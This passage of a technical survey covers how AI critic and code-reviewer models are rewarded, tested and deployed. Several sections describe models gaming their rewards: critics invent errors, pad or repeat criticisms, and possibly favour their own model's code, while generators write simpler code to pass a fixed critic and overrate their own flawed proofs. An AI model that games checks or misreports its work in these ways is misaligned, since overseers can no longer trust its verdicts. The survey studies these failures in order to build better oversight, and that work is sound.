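- "incorrect": −1.0(1 − p) + 0.5p = 1.5p − 1
- "unsure": −0.1

The verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" earn the critic the same average reward when p, the probability that the answer is wrong, is 0.68. Below that, the critic earns more by passing the answer, even when the answer is more likely wrong than right. At p = 0.6, for example, "correct" earns 0.1 on average and "incorrect" loses 0.1. The reward in *Stepwise Think-Critique* treats both kinds of mistake alike, so its threshold is 0.5.

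The verdict "unsure" never has the highest expected reward. At p = 0.68, where the critic has the most reason to hesitate, the other two verdicts each earn 0.02 on average and "unsure" loses 0.1. Items labelled "unsure" don't change this, because the verdict "correct" earns 0.1 on them and "unsure" earns nothing. Xiao and colleagues intended the table to let the critic abstain when uncertain, but a critic that maximises this reward will stop abstaining. This is consistent with their results, in which "unsure" verdicts became less common after training. If "unsure" earned 0.1 on correct and incorrect answers, it would be the best choice between p = 0.60 and p = 0.73.

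A developer can set the threshold by changing the rewards in the table. On a correct answer, passing earns 0.7 − (−1.0) = 1.7 more than flagging. On a wrong answer, flagging earns 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8 more than passing. The threshold is therefore 1.7/(1.7 + 0.8) = 0.68. Raising the penalty for a missed error from 0.3 to 1.2 would make both differences 1.7 and lower the threshold to 0.5.

The diagnosis reward in the second stage also moves the threshold, by an amount that depends on the size of the reward. If it added 0.5 on average for a correctly flagged error and nothing for a correctly passed answer, the threshold would fall to 1.7/(1.7 + 1.3), or about 0.57. The second stage could then make the critic flag answers more readily as well as explain errors better.

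### What each stage changed

Xiao and colleagues compared critics from before training, after the first stage and after both:

| Critic | Harmful edits, HotpotQA | Corrected answers, HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| Untrained | 23.1% | 2.6% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| After stage one | 0.9% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| After both stages | 1.8% | 28.2% | 50.6% | 57.5% |

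The first stage nearly eliminated harmful edits, but the critic then corrected almost nothing, much like a critic that never reports errors. The second stage made it useful while adding few harmful edits. These results are as expected from the rewards, since the first stage mainly penalizes false alarms and the second rewards diagnosing errors.

The first two columns can't be shares of all the answers. If they were, the full critic would have raised accuracy on HotpotQA by about 26 percentage points instead of two. The two columns are more useful for comparing the critics than for predicting how much a critic will help.

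The smaller accuracy differences also need careful interpretation. On NQ, the stage-one critic caused slightly more harmful edits (0.5%) than corrections (0.3%), yet accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Part of that gain may be due to chance or to the generator's second attempt, since the revision prompt tells it to solve the question again and treat the critique as a hint that could be wrong. A second attempt is unlikely to explain the full 5.9-point gain, because revising with the untrained critic lowered accuracy.

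### Spending the same data on the generator

A developer could use the annotated examples to improve the generator instead of training a critic. Xiao and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the generator on the same data.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | NQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| Generator with further training | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| Original generator with trained critic | 50.6% | 57.5% |

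The two approaches did equally well on HotpotQA, the source of the training questions. Their scores differed by 0.1 points, which is negligible given that the further-trained generator scored 49.6% in one run and 51.4% in another. On NQ, which supplied no training questions, the critic scored 5.8 points higher. A critic may transfer better because checking an answer against a document is similar across datasets, while further training on HotpotQA mostly teaches the generator to answer HotpotQA questions.

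The comparison favours the critic in two ways. The generator had already trained on these questions, so it had less to learn from them. The critic's system also does more work for each question, because it writes an answer, a critique and a second answer. A generator with further training and two attempts per question would be a fairer comparison.

### Paying for a better revision

CRITIC-R1's rewards depend on a teacher's verdict and wording. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RCO (refinement-oriented critique optimisation), which instead rewards a critique for helping the generator improve its answer. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the generator writes five revisions from each. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original answer in both orders. A win for the revision counts as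 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The critique's reward is the average over its ten comparisons, so six wins, two ties and two losses give 0.7.

Training then moves the critic towards a distribution in which a critique's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). With β = 0.2, if two critiques were equally probable to begin with, one that scores 0.9 becomes e² (about 7.4) times as probable as one that scores 0.5.

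For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the same critics on preferences between critiques, with Qwen2.5-72B judging which critique was better. GPT-4 scored the generators' revisions against the original answers. With Llama-3-8B as the critic, the average score was 75.8 before training, 72.9 after training on preferences and 84.3 after RCO. Training on preferences raised the scores of the other four critics or left them level, but RCO led to higher scores with all five.

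Human evaluators compared the RCO-trained Llama-3-8B with three other critics on 200 answers. The figures show how much more often they preferred RCO's output than the alternative's:

| RCO compared with | Critiques | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3-8B | +31.0 points | +22.5 points |
| Llama-3-8B trained on critique preferences | +8.5 points | +20.5 points |
| Untrained Llama-3-70B | +50.5 points | +19.5 points |

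People liked the preference-trained critic's critiques almost as much as RCO's, but the revisions based on them were no better than those from the other two alternatives. Its critiques tended to contain thorough analysis but vague advice. How much a judge likes a critique is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help.

RCO's reward has a similar weakness. When the original answer is already right, a critic that suggests no changes can expect to score 0.5, for a tie. If it suggests a change that makes the answer sound better to the judge, it can score up to 1. The reward therefore encourages the critic to find fault with good answers and to recommend whatever style the judge prefers. But some of RCO's gains are in correctness. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 71.0% of revisions were correct with the trained Llama-3-8B critic, compared with 58.1% with the untrained one.

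### When the reward is a correct revision

An answer key removes the judge's taste from the reward, but the critic can still learn the wrong lesson. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three rewards on school mathematics:

- 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise
- the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score
- 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 if the revision is wrong

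The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so it preserved correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. For any one answer, these two rewards differ only by a constant, which explains why they had the same effect. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so it fixed more errors but also spoiled more correct answers.

An invented example shows how the rewards can lead to different behaviour. Suppose that flagging a wrong answer leads to a correct revision 20% of the time, flagging a correct answer spoils it 40% of the time, and the generator leaves unflagged answers unchanged. Let p be the critic's probability that an answer is wrong. Under the first reward, flagging raises the expected reward if 0.2p is greater than 0.4(1 − p), which requires p to be above 0.67. Under the third, spoiling a correct answer loses only 0.2, so flagging raises the expected reward whenever p is above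 0.29. Both thresholds depend on how the generator responds to criticism, not on how well the critic can recognise errors, so a critic trained with one generator may flag too rarely or too often with another.

In all three experiments, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues responded by training in two stages, much as CRITIC-R1 does. The first stage rewards only correct verdicts. The second gives a reward of 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalizes drift from the stage-one critic.

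| Training, Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH test | Accuracy after revision | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Stage one only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage two only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Stage two without the verdict reward or the drift penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Rewarding verdicts in stage one made the largest difference to their accuracy, raising it by about 12 points. The order of the stages matters less. Stage two alone, which rewards verdicts and revisions together, comes within a point of the full method's accuracy after revision. The critic and generator in these tests started from the same base model, and the experiments did not measure whether the critic still favoured that model's errors.

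A critic rewarded for correct revisions can also exploit the reward by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in the critique. The generator then copies the solution, and the critic gets the full reward without locating any error. The filter that Jin and colleagues use for weak critics would help if a developer applied it as a reward, because it also checks that the critique is useful guidance.

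### Right verdicts and invented errors

Verdict rewards have a different loophole, since a critic can correctly reject an answer but give a made-up reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identified this problem in a critic for mathematical proofs. The critic lists a proof's problems and gives the proof a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is an expert's score. If the expert gave a proof 0, a critic that also gives 0 earns the full reward, even if the errors it lists do not exist.

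The researchers therefore trained a second critic, called a meta-verifier, to check the problems the first one listed. Experts rated a sample of critiques on whether the reported problems were real and justified the proof score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The researchers then multiplied the original reward by the predicted rating. A critique with the right proof score but a predicted rating of 0.5 now received a reward of 0.5, and one that reported only invented errors could receive zero.

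The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the rise may come from the critic learning to write critiques that this particular model scores highly. New expert scores would show how much of the rise reflects better critiques.

Checking a reported error is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The critic analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every analysis that reports a problem. If the vote upholds enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it upholds no reported problem, the proof receives a score of 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human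 labelling. It can still label a faulty proof as correct if the critic misses the same error every time.

The same project found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the generator's reward to 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the accuracy and quality of its self-assessment. A generator that writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect earns 0. If it admits the errors and describes them well, it can earn 0.24, though writing a good proof earns more.

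*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends the meta-verifier to critics of generated images, which must justify every rejection. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a meta-verifier, which compares the errors the critic reports with those experts have marked in the proof, and counts reported errors that don't match as false positives. The experts' marks are better evidence than a model's own reading of the proof, but experts have to mark every training proof.

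*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a judge that knows the correct final answer and sorts each reported error into one of three groups. A new error is a mistake in its own right, a propagated error is valid reasoning from an earlier mistake, and the rest are not errors. In the jacket problem from the discussion of SCRIT, taking 20% of the sale price is a new error, and adding the resulting £16 to £80 is a propagated error. A critic that flagged only the addition would correctly judge the solution to be wrong but would direct the generator to the wrong step.

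### Signs that a critic is gaming its reward

Scoring the reasons creates further loopholes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes two that appeared when a model was rewarded for critiques that resembled human ones. The first reward measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, and the model learned to write far too many criticisms. If a person lists two faults and the model lists 20 that include both, its recall is 100% even though the other 18 match nothing the person wrote.

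The researchers switched to F1, which would give that list only 18%. After long training, the model learned to raise its score by repeating the same criticism. Its outputs became very long, and the reward for its critiques kept rising while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The researchers then changed the scoring prompt to check for repetition first.

The generator can also exploit the critic if the critic never changes during training. In *RLAC*, this happened with both code and biographies. In the code experiments, a fixed critic came to propose slight variations on its earlier tests, and the generator passed them by writing simpler programs instead of fixing its bugs. The generator solved 92.1% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 93.3% when the critic kept learning.

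A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that a critic is improving. During training, a developer can track the detection rate and false alarm rate on held-out answers, the number and length of criticisms, and the share of reported errors that people confirm. If the reward rises while these measures stay flat or get worse, the developer should go back to an earlier version of the critic and fix the reward before training further.

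## Testing the critic and deciding when it should speak

After training, the developer has to test the critic on questions and generators that were not used in training. Five tests cover the main ways a critic can fail. Their order matters because failing an early test can make a later result look better than it is. For example, a critic that flags every answer will never seem to favour its own errors.

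### Five tests for a finished critic

The developer starts with the detection rate and false alarm rate on each unfamiliar generator, listed from weakest to strongest, because critics catch fewer of a strong generator's errors. Measuring the false alarm rate requires a large sample, since a critic that raises no false alarms on 100 correct answers could still have a false alarm rate of 3%. If 10% of answers are wrong and the critic catches 60% of them, precision falls from 87% to 69% when the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%.

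This test should use errors that generators made naturally. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught CriticGPT to leave many types of error out of its critiques because they were rare among the inserted bugs it had trained on. A test made only of inserted bugs would not have shown this.

The next test compares the critic's miss rates on matched sets of its own errors and other models' errors, with an outside critic as a control. A critic usually writes no answers once trained, so its "own" errors are those in answers by the model it was built from. Running the same comparison on that model before critic training shows whether training narrowed the gap between the two miss rates.

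The third test keeps the answer fixed and changes the documents. The library answer was, "The library closed in March 2019. The whole building reopened in June 2020."

| Documents the critic receives | Right response |
|---|---|
| Both originals | Wrong: Document 2 gives June 2020 for the reading room only |
| Document 2 removed | Unsupported: no document gives a reopening date |
| Document 2 edited so that the whole building reopened in June 2020 | No error |
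| Documents about a different library | Unsupported: neither document is about this library |

A critic that gives the same verdict in all four cases is not using the documents. The developer should report how often the verdict changes when it should, and repeat the test by pairing correct answers with documents edited to contradict them.

People then check whether the critic's stated reasons are real, without knowing which critic wrote them. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors four unlabelled critiques of the same program side by side and had them rate each on a seven-point scale for several faults, including invented problems and nitpicks. The contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique had caught a specified bug than about whether it had invented one, so each reason needs more than one rater. Raters also need time. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying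 Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments from OpenAI's code reviewer and discovering after an hour of investigation that they were right. A second model can check more critiques than people can, but people need to check a sample of its judgments.

The last test counts how many wrong answers the generator fixes and how many correct ones it spoils when it revises its answers using the critiques. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. One critic leads the generator to fix 30 of them and spoil 20 correct answers, and another leads it to fix 11 and spoil one. Both raise accuracy from 90% to 91%, but the first spoils 20 times as many correct answers. A control run, in which the generator tries again without a critique, shows how many of the fixes needed the critic.

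### Detection and accuracy in CRITIC-R1

CRITIC-R1 raised accuracy on all five of its datasets, by 3.0 points on average compared with using no critic. Yet Xiao and colleagues found that training roughly halved the share of wrong answers it flagged:

| Dataset | Precision, before → after | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 73.3% → 71.9% | 31.1% → 17.6% | 10.9% → 5.9% |
| HotpotQA | 68.8% → 79.1% | 30.1% → 16.7% | 17.0% → 5.0% |
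| TriviaQA | 49.6% → 60.9% | 31.8% → 16.2% | 9.2% → 2.7% |
| ASQA | 78.1% → 81.9% | 36.6% → 20.3% | 11.9% → 4.5% |
| PopQA | 67.7% → 76.2% | 35.8% → 17.8% | 15.5% → 4.7% |
| Average | 67.5% → 74.0% | 33.1% → 17.7% | 12.9% → 4.6% |

Much of this change could come from a stricter threshold for flagging errors alone. A critic that drops its least certain flags usually becomes more precise without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the untrained critic were made strict enough to reach a 4.6% false alarm rate, it would still catch about 16% of errors, close to the trained critic's 17.7%. This is a rough estimate, which assumes that the critic's levels of suspicion for correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. A direct test would run the untrained critic several times on each answer, count only the flags it repeats most consistently, and compare the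 two critics at the same false alarm rate.

The accuracy gains are weak evidence that the critic detects errors. It flagged only 17.7% of the wrong answers, but 25.5% became correct after refinement, so at least 7.8 percentage points came from answers it never called wrong. Some revisions may have followed an "unsure" verdict, and a second attempt can fix an answer without the critic's help. After training, the critic's detection rate fell by nearly half, while the share of wrong answers that the generator corrected rose slightly, from 23.2% to 25.5%.

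The corrections also don't match the gain in accuracy. About 42% of the original answers were wrong, so correcting a quarter of them should have raised accuracy by nearly 11 points, but it rose by three. Either refinement made many correct answers wrong, or the figures are based on different definitions of a wrong answer. A table of right and wrong answers before and after refinement would show which explanation is correct.

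These results also cannot show whether self-preference fell, because the main experiments test criticism of only one generator's answers, with no other model's errors for comparison.

### When most answers are right

CRITIC-R1's precision of 74% depends on the generator being wrong 42% of the time. If a better generator gave 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and both critics flagged answers at the same rates as before, the trained critic would flag about 18 of the wrong answers (17.7% of 100) and 41 of the correct ones (4.6% of 900). Its precision would be about 30%. The untrained critic would flag 33 wrong answers and 116 correct ones, for a precision of 22%.

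A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 17.7/4.6, or about 3.8. Odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 3.8 to 9, which is a precision of about 30%. To keep its precision at 74% with this generator and the same detection rate, the critic would need a false alarm rate of about 0.7%. Precision might be even lower than 30%, since a better generator's errors are also harder to detect.

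McAleese and colleagues saw this happen when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. The critic's flags were therefore a good guide to which answers to recheck, even though about three in four did not lead to a much lower rating.

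### CriticGPT's search procedure

A developer can change how readily a critic speaks without retraining it. CriticGPT did this in 2024 by writing many critiques of a program and selecting one. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the program, each followed by a comment on what is wrong with it. The search works as follows:

1. The search program adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick out a passage and criticise it. The critic writes four versions.
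2. A reward model, trained to predict how people would rate a critique, scores the versions. The search program keeps the best two.
3. The search program opens another quotation at the end of each, and the critic writes four continuations of both.
4. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search program selects the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

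The constant λ sets how much each complaint adds to a critique's total score. Suppose a critique with two complaints scores 1.5 before this addition and one with five complaints scores 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the critique with two complaints ranks higher. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.4, so the one with five ranks higher.

McAleese and colleagues tried four search settings, which averaged two to five complaints. Longer critiques caught more of the serious bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than any search setting, because they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone while including fewer invented ones.

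In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a hard competition problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early model, generated without the search, did not significantly change their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation, because they had sampled many programs to find each pair but gave the critic only one attempt.

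### What a comment is worth

McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between found and invented bugs was best. The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in the article *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for OpenAI's newer code reviewer, which comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). The reviewer should make the comments that maximise

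P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where C(saved) is the cost that a correct comment prevents, C(verification) is the cost of checking the comment, and C(false alarm) is the damage a wrong one does. Setting the expression to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

P(correct) = [C(verification) + C(false alarm)] / [C(saved) + C(false alarm)]

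If fixing a bug later would take 60 minutes, checking a comment takes five and a false alarm wastes another ten, the critic should comment only when the probability that it is right is above 15/70, or 21%. For a spelling mistake that would take six minutes to fix later, the threshold is 15/16, or 94%. A comment that would save less time than it takes to check is not worth making, even if it is certain to be right.

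A critic's written verdict is not a probability, but the developer can run the critic eight times on each answer and count the flags. These invented results are for 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong:

| The system comments if the critic flags in at least | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision | Value if an error costs 60 minutes | Value if it costs 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
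| 2 of 8 runs | 70 | 180 | 28% | 1,150 minutes | 17,950 minutes |
| 5 of 8 runs | 50 | 45 | 53% | 2,075 minutes | 14,075 minutes |
| 8 of 8 runs | 20 | 5 | 80% | 1,025 minutes | 5,825 minutes |

The middle setting is best for ordinary errors, and the setting that flags the most is best for serious errors. The most precise setting is never best in this example because it misses too many errors.

False alarms also reduce people's trust in the critic, which is hard to express in minutes. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted missing some errors in exchange for higher precision, because people stop using a noisy tool and then it catches no errors. According to an OpenAI customer story, engineers at the software company Datadog ignored earlier AI reviewers because the suggestions were too shallow or too noisy.

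### Why the reviewer reads and runs the code

Most earlier code reviewers saw only the lines that a change added or removed, and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to all of a project's files and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example that shows why context helps. A one-line change renames an internal message from "completed" to "done". The program still compiles and the change looks like routine tidying, but other software listens for the old name and would stop receiving the message. A reviewer can find that problem only by looking beyond the changed line. If the search shows that nothing depends on the old name, the reviewer should stay silent. Repository access helps a reviewer check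 code in the same way that retrieved documents help check a factual answer, and running the code lets the reviewer test a suspicion before reporting it.

OpenAI uses different checkers to train its code generator and to review finished work. During training, a checker should catch as many errors as possible, and false alarms matter less because no person has to read them. It can also receive extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the programmer wanted. A deployed reviewer often has only an incomplete description of the task, and each false alarm makes people more likely to stop reading its comments.

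Using the same checker to train a generator and to review its finished code is also risky. A generator trained too long against a checker may learn to produce whatever the checker scores highly, such as overly cautious or stylised code. The checker is then likely to approve that code in review, because it rewarded the same traits during training.

### When the reviewer checks its own model's code

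OpenAI's reviewer and its code generator, Codex, use the same underlying model for different tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

These figures show that the reviewer finds things worth changing in its own model's code, but not whether it is lenient, because the percentages count only the comments it made and leave out any errors it did not mention. A reviewer that commented on its own model's code only when it was certain might even have a higher success rate there than on other code.

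The seven-point difference also has an ordinary explanation. Suppose that authors change the code exactly when a comment is right, and that the reviewer has the same detection and false alarm rates on human-written and Codex-written code. If 20% of the human-written changes and 16% of the Codex-written ones contain an error, that difference alone would lower the success rate from 53% to 46%. People may also be less willing to revise code they didn't write.

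In a more controlled test, Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then counted how many the current version found again. It consistently found more of the problems in human-written code than in model-written code, and reducing its reasoning hurt its performance more on model-written code. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the errors in model-written code were harder for any reviewer to see. The test set also leaves out every error that the earlier reviewer missed, including any that the model misses both when writing code and when reviewing it.

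The researchers acknowledge they have no "clean direct measurement" of whether the generator learns to get around its own reviewer. Their proxies suggest the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code as on people's. Having another company's model review both sets of code would be more informative.

Public data from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, don't settle the question either. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, collected 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI product had reviewed:

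| Reviewer | Comments per pull request by its own product | Comments per pull request by other products |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |

Three of the four reviewers commented more on their own product's work. This is only weak evidence against leniency, because the pull requests may differ in size, language and number of errors, and a few with very many comments account for most of the gap. Nobody checked whether the comments were right. A product can also run several models, and two products can share one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose inserting known bugs into equivalent pull requests by known models, hiding which model wrote each one, and comparing how many bugs the same model, a related model and an independent model each find.

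### Results from deployment in 2026

Most published results from 2026 record how programmers responded to comments, and they vary greatly with the method of counting. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company's engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then verify them to remove false alarms before the system posts anything.

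Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, report a much worse reception for CodeRabbit, a reviewer popular in open-source projects. Of 31,073 comments that drew a reply, programmers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. They commonly rejected comments that were invalid or did not fit the project's practices.

The figures come from different products and use different denominators. A bad finding that an engineer ignores without marking probably doesn't count against Anthropic's reviewer. The CodeRabbit figures leave out the roughly nine in ten comments that nobody answered, and a programmer who agrees with a suggestion can apply it without replying. Anthropic's figure therefore probably understates false alarms, while CodeRabbit's probably overstate them, and neither company's figures give a detection rate.

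Lin, Liang and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments programmers would reject, so that a system could withhold them. The best reached an F1 score of 76%, which may be only slightly better than predicting rejection every time. That would score about 72% if the reported score is for rejected comments and the test data have the same proportion of them. A filter trained this way would also learn to withhold true comments that programmers tend to dislike.

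Telling the reviewer what matters in a particular project seems more promising. Srikanth tested OpenAI's reviewer on known violations of a project's written rules, mixed with harmless changes that resembled them. The reviewer found 98% of the violations it was supposed to report when it had the rules, and 58.3% when it didn't. The 98% applies only to problems that somebody had written a rule for. Srikanth also checked whether the reviewer stayed silent on the harmless changes and still found ordinary bugs that no rule covered. Broad rules easily led to unnecessary comments, while short rules for a particular part of the code worked better.

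### What a clean review is worth

People can also read too much into a critic's failure to report errors. At CRITIC-R1's detection and false alarm rates after training, if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the critic would pass about 941 answers, 82 of them wrong. A clean review would lower the chance of an error only from 10% to 8.7%. A critic with a 60% detection rate and a 3% false alarm rate would lower it only to 4.4%.

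Trębacz reports that some people already treat approval from OpenAI's reviewer as a sign that code is safe. Programmers elsewhere have noticed the risk of over-reliance. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who answered questions about AI review, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI, and 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Developers suggested useful remedies for the other main problems with AI review, but none for over-reliance.

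Human review may also weaken because there is too much code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, AI came to review more of them than people did, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Reassuringly, the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, but they count only errors that somebody noticed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place.

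Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a change with a person, and Srikanth describes OpenAI's reviewer as an addition to tests and required approvals. Those rules keep a person involved but don't ensure careful reading. To measure how carefully people read, a developer can give reviewers answers with known errors that the critic missed, and show half of the reviewers a message that the critic found nothing. If reviewers without the message catch 40% of the errors and those with it catch 25%, the message is making people less careful. The developer could then remove it or replace it with the critic's measured miss rate on similar answers.
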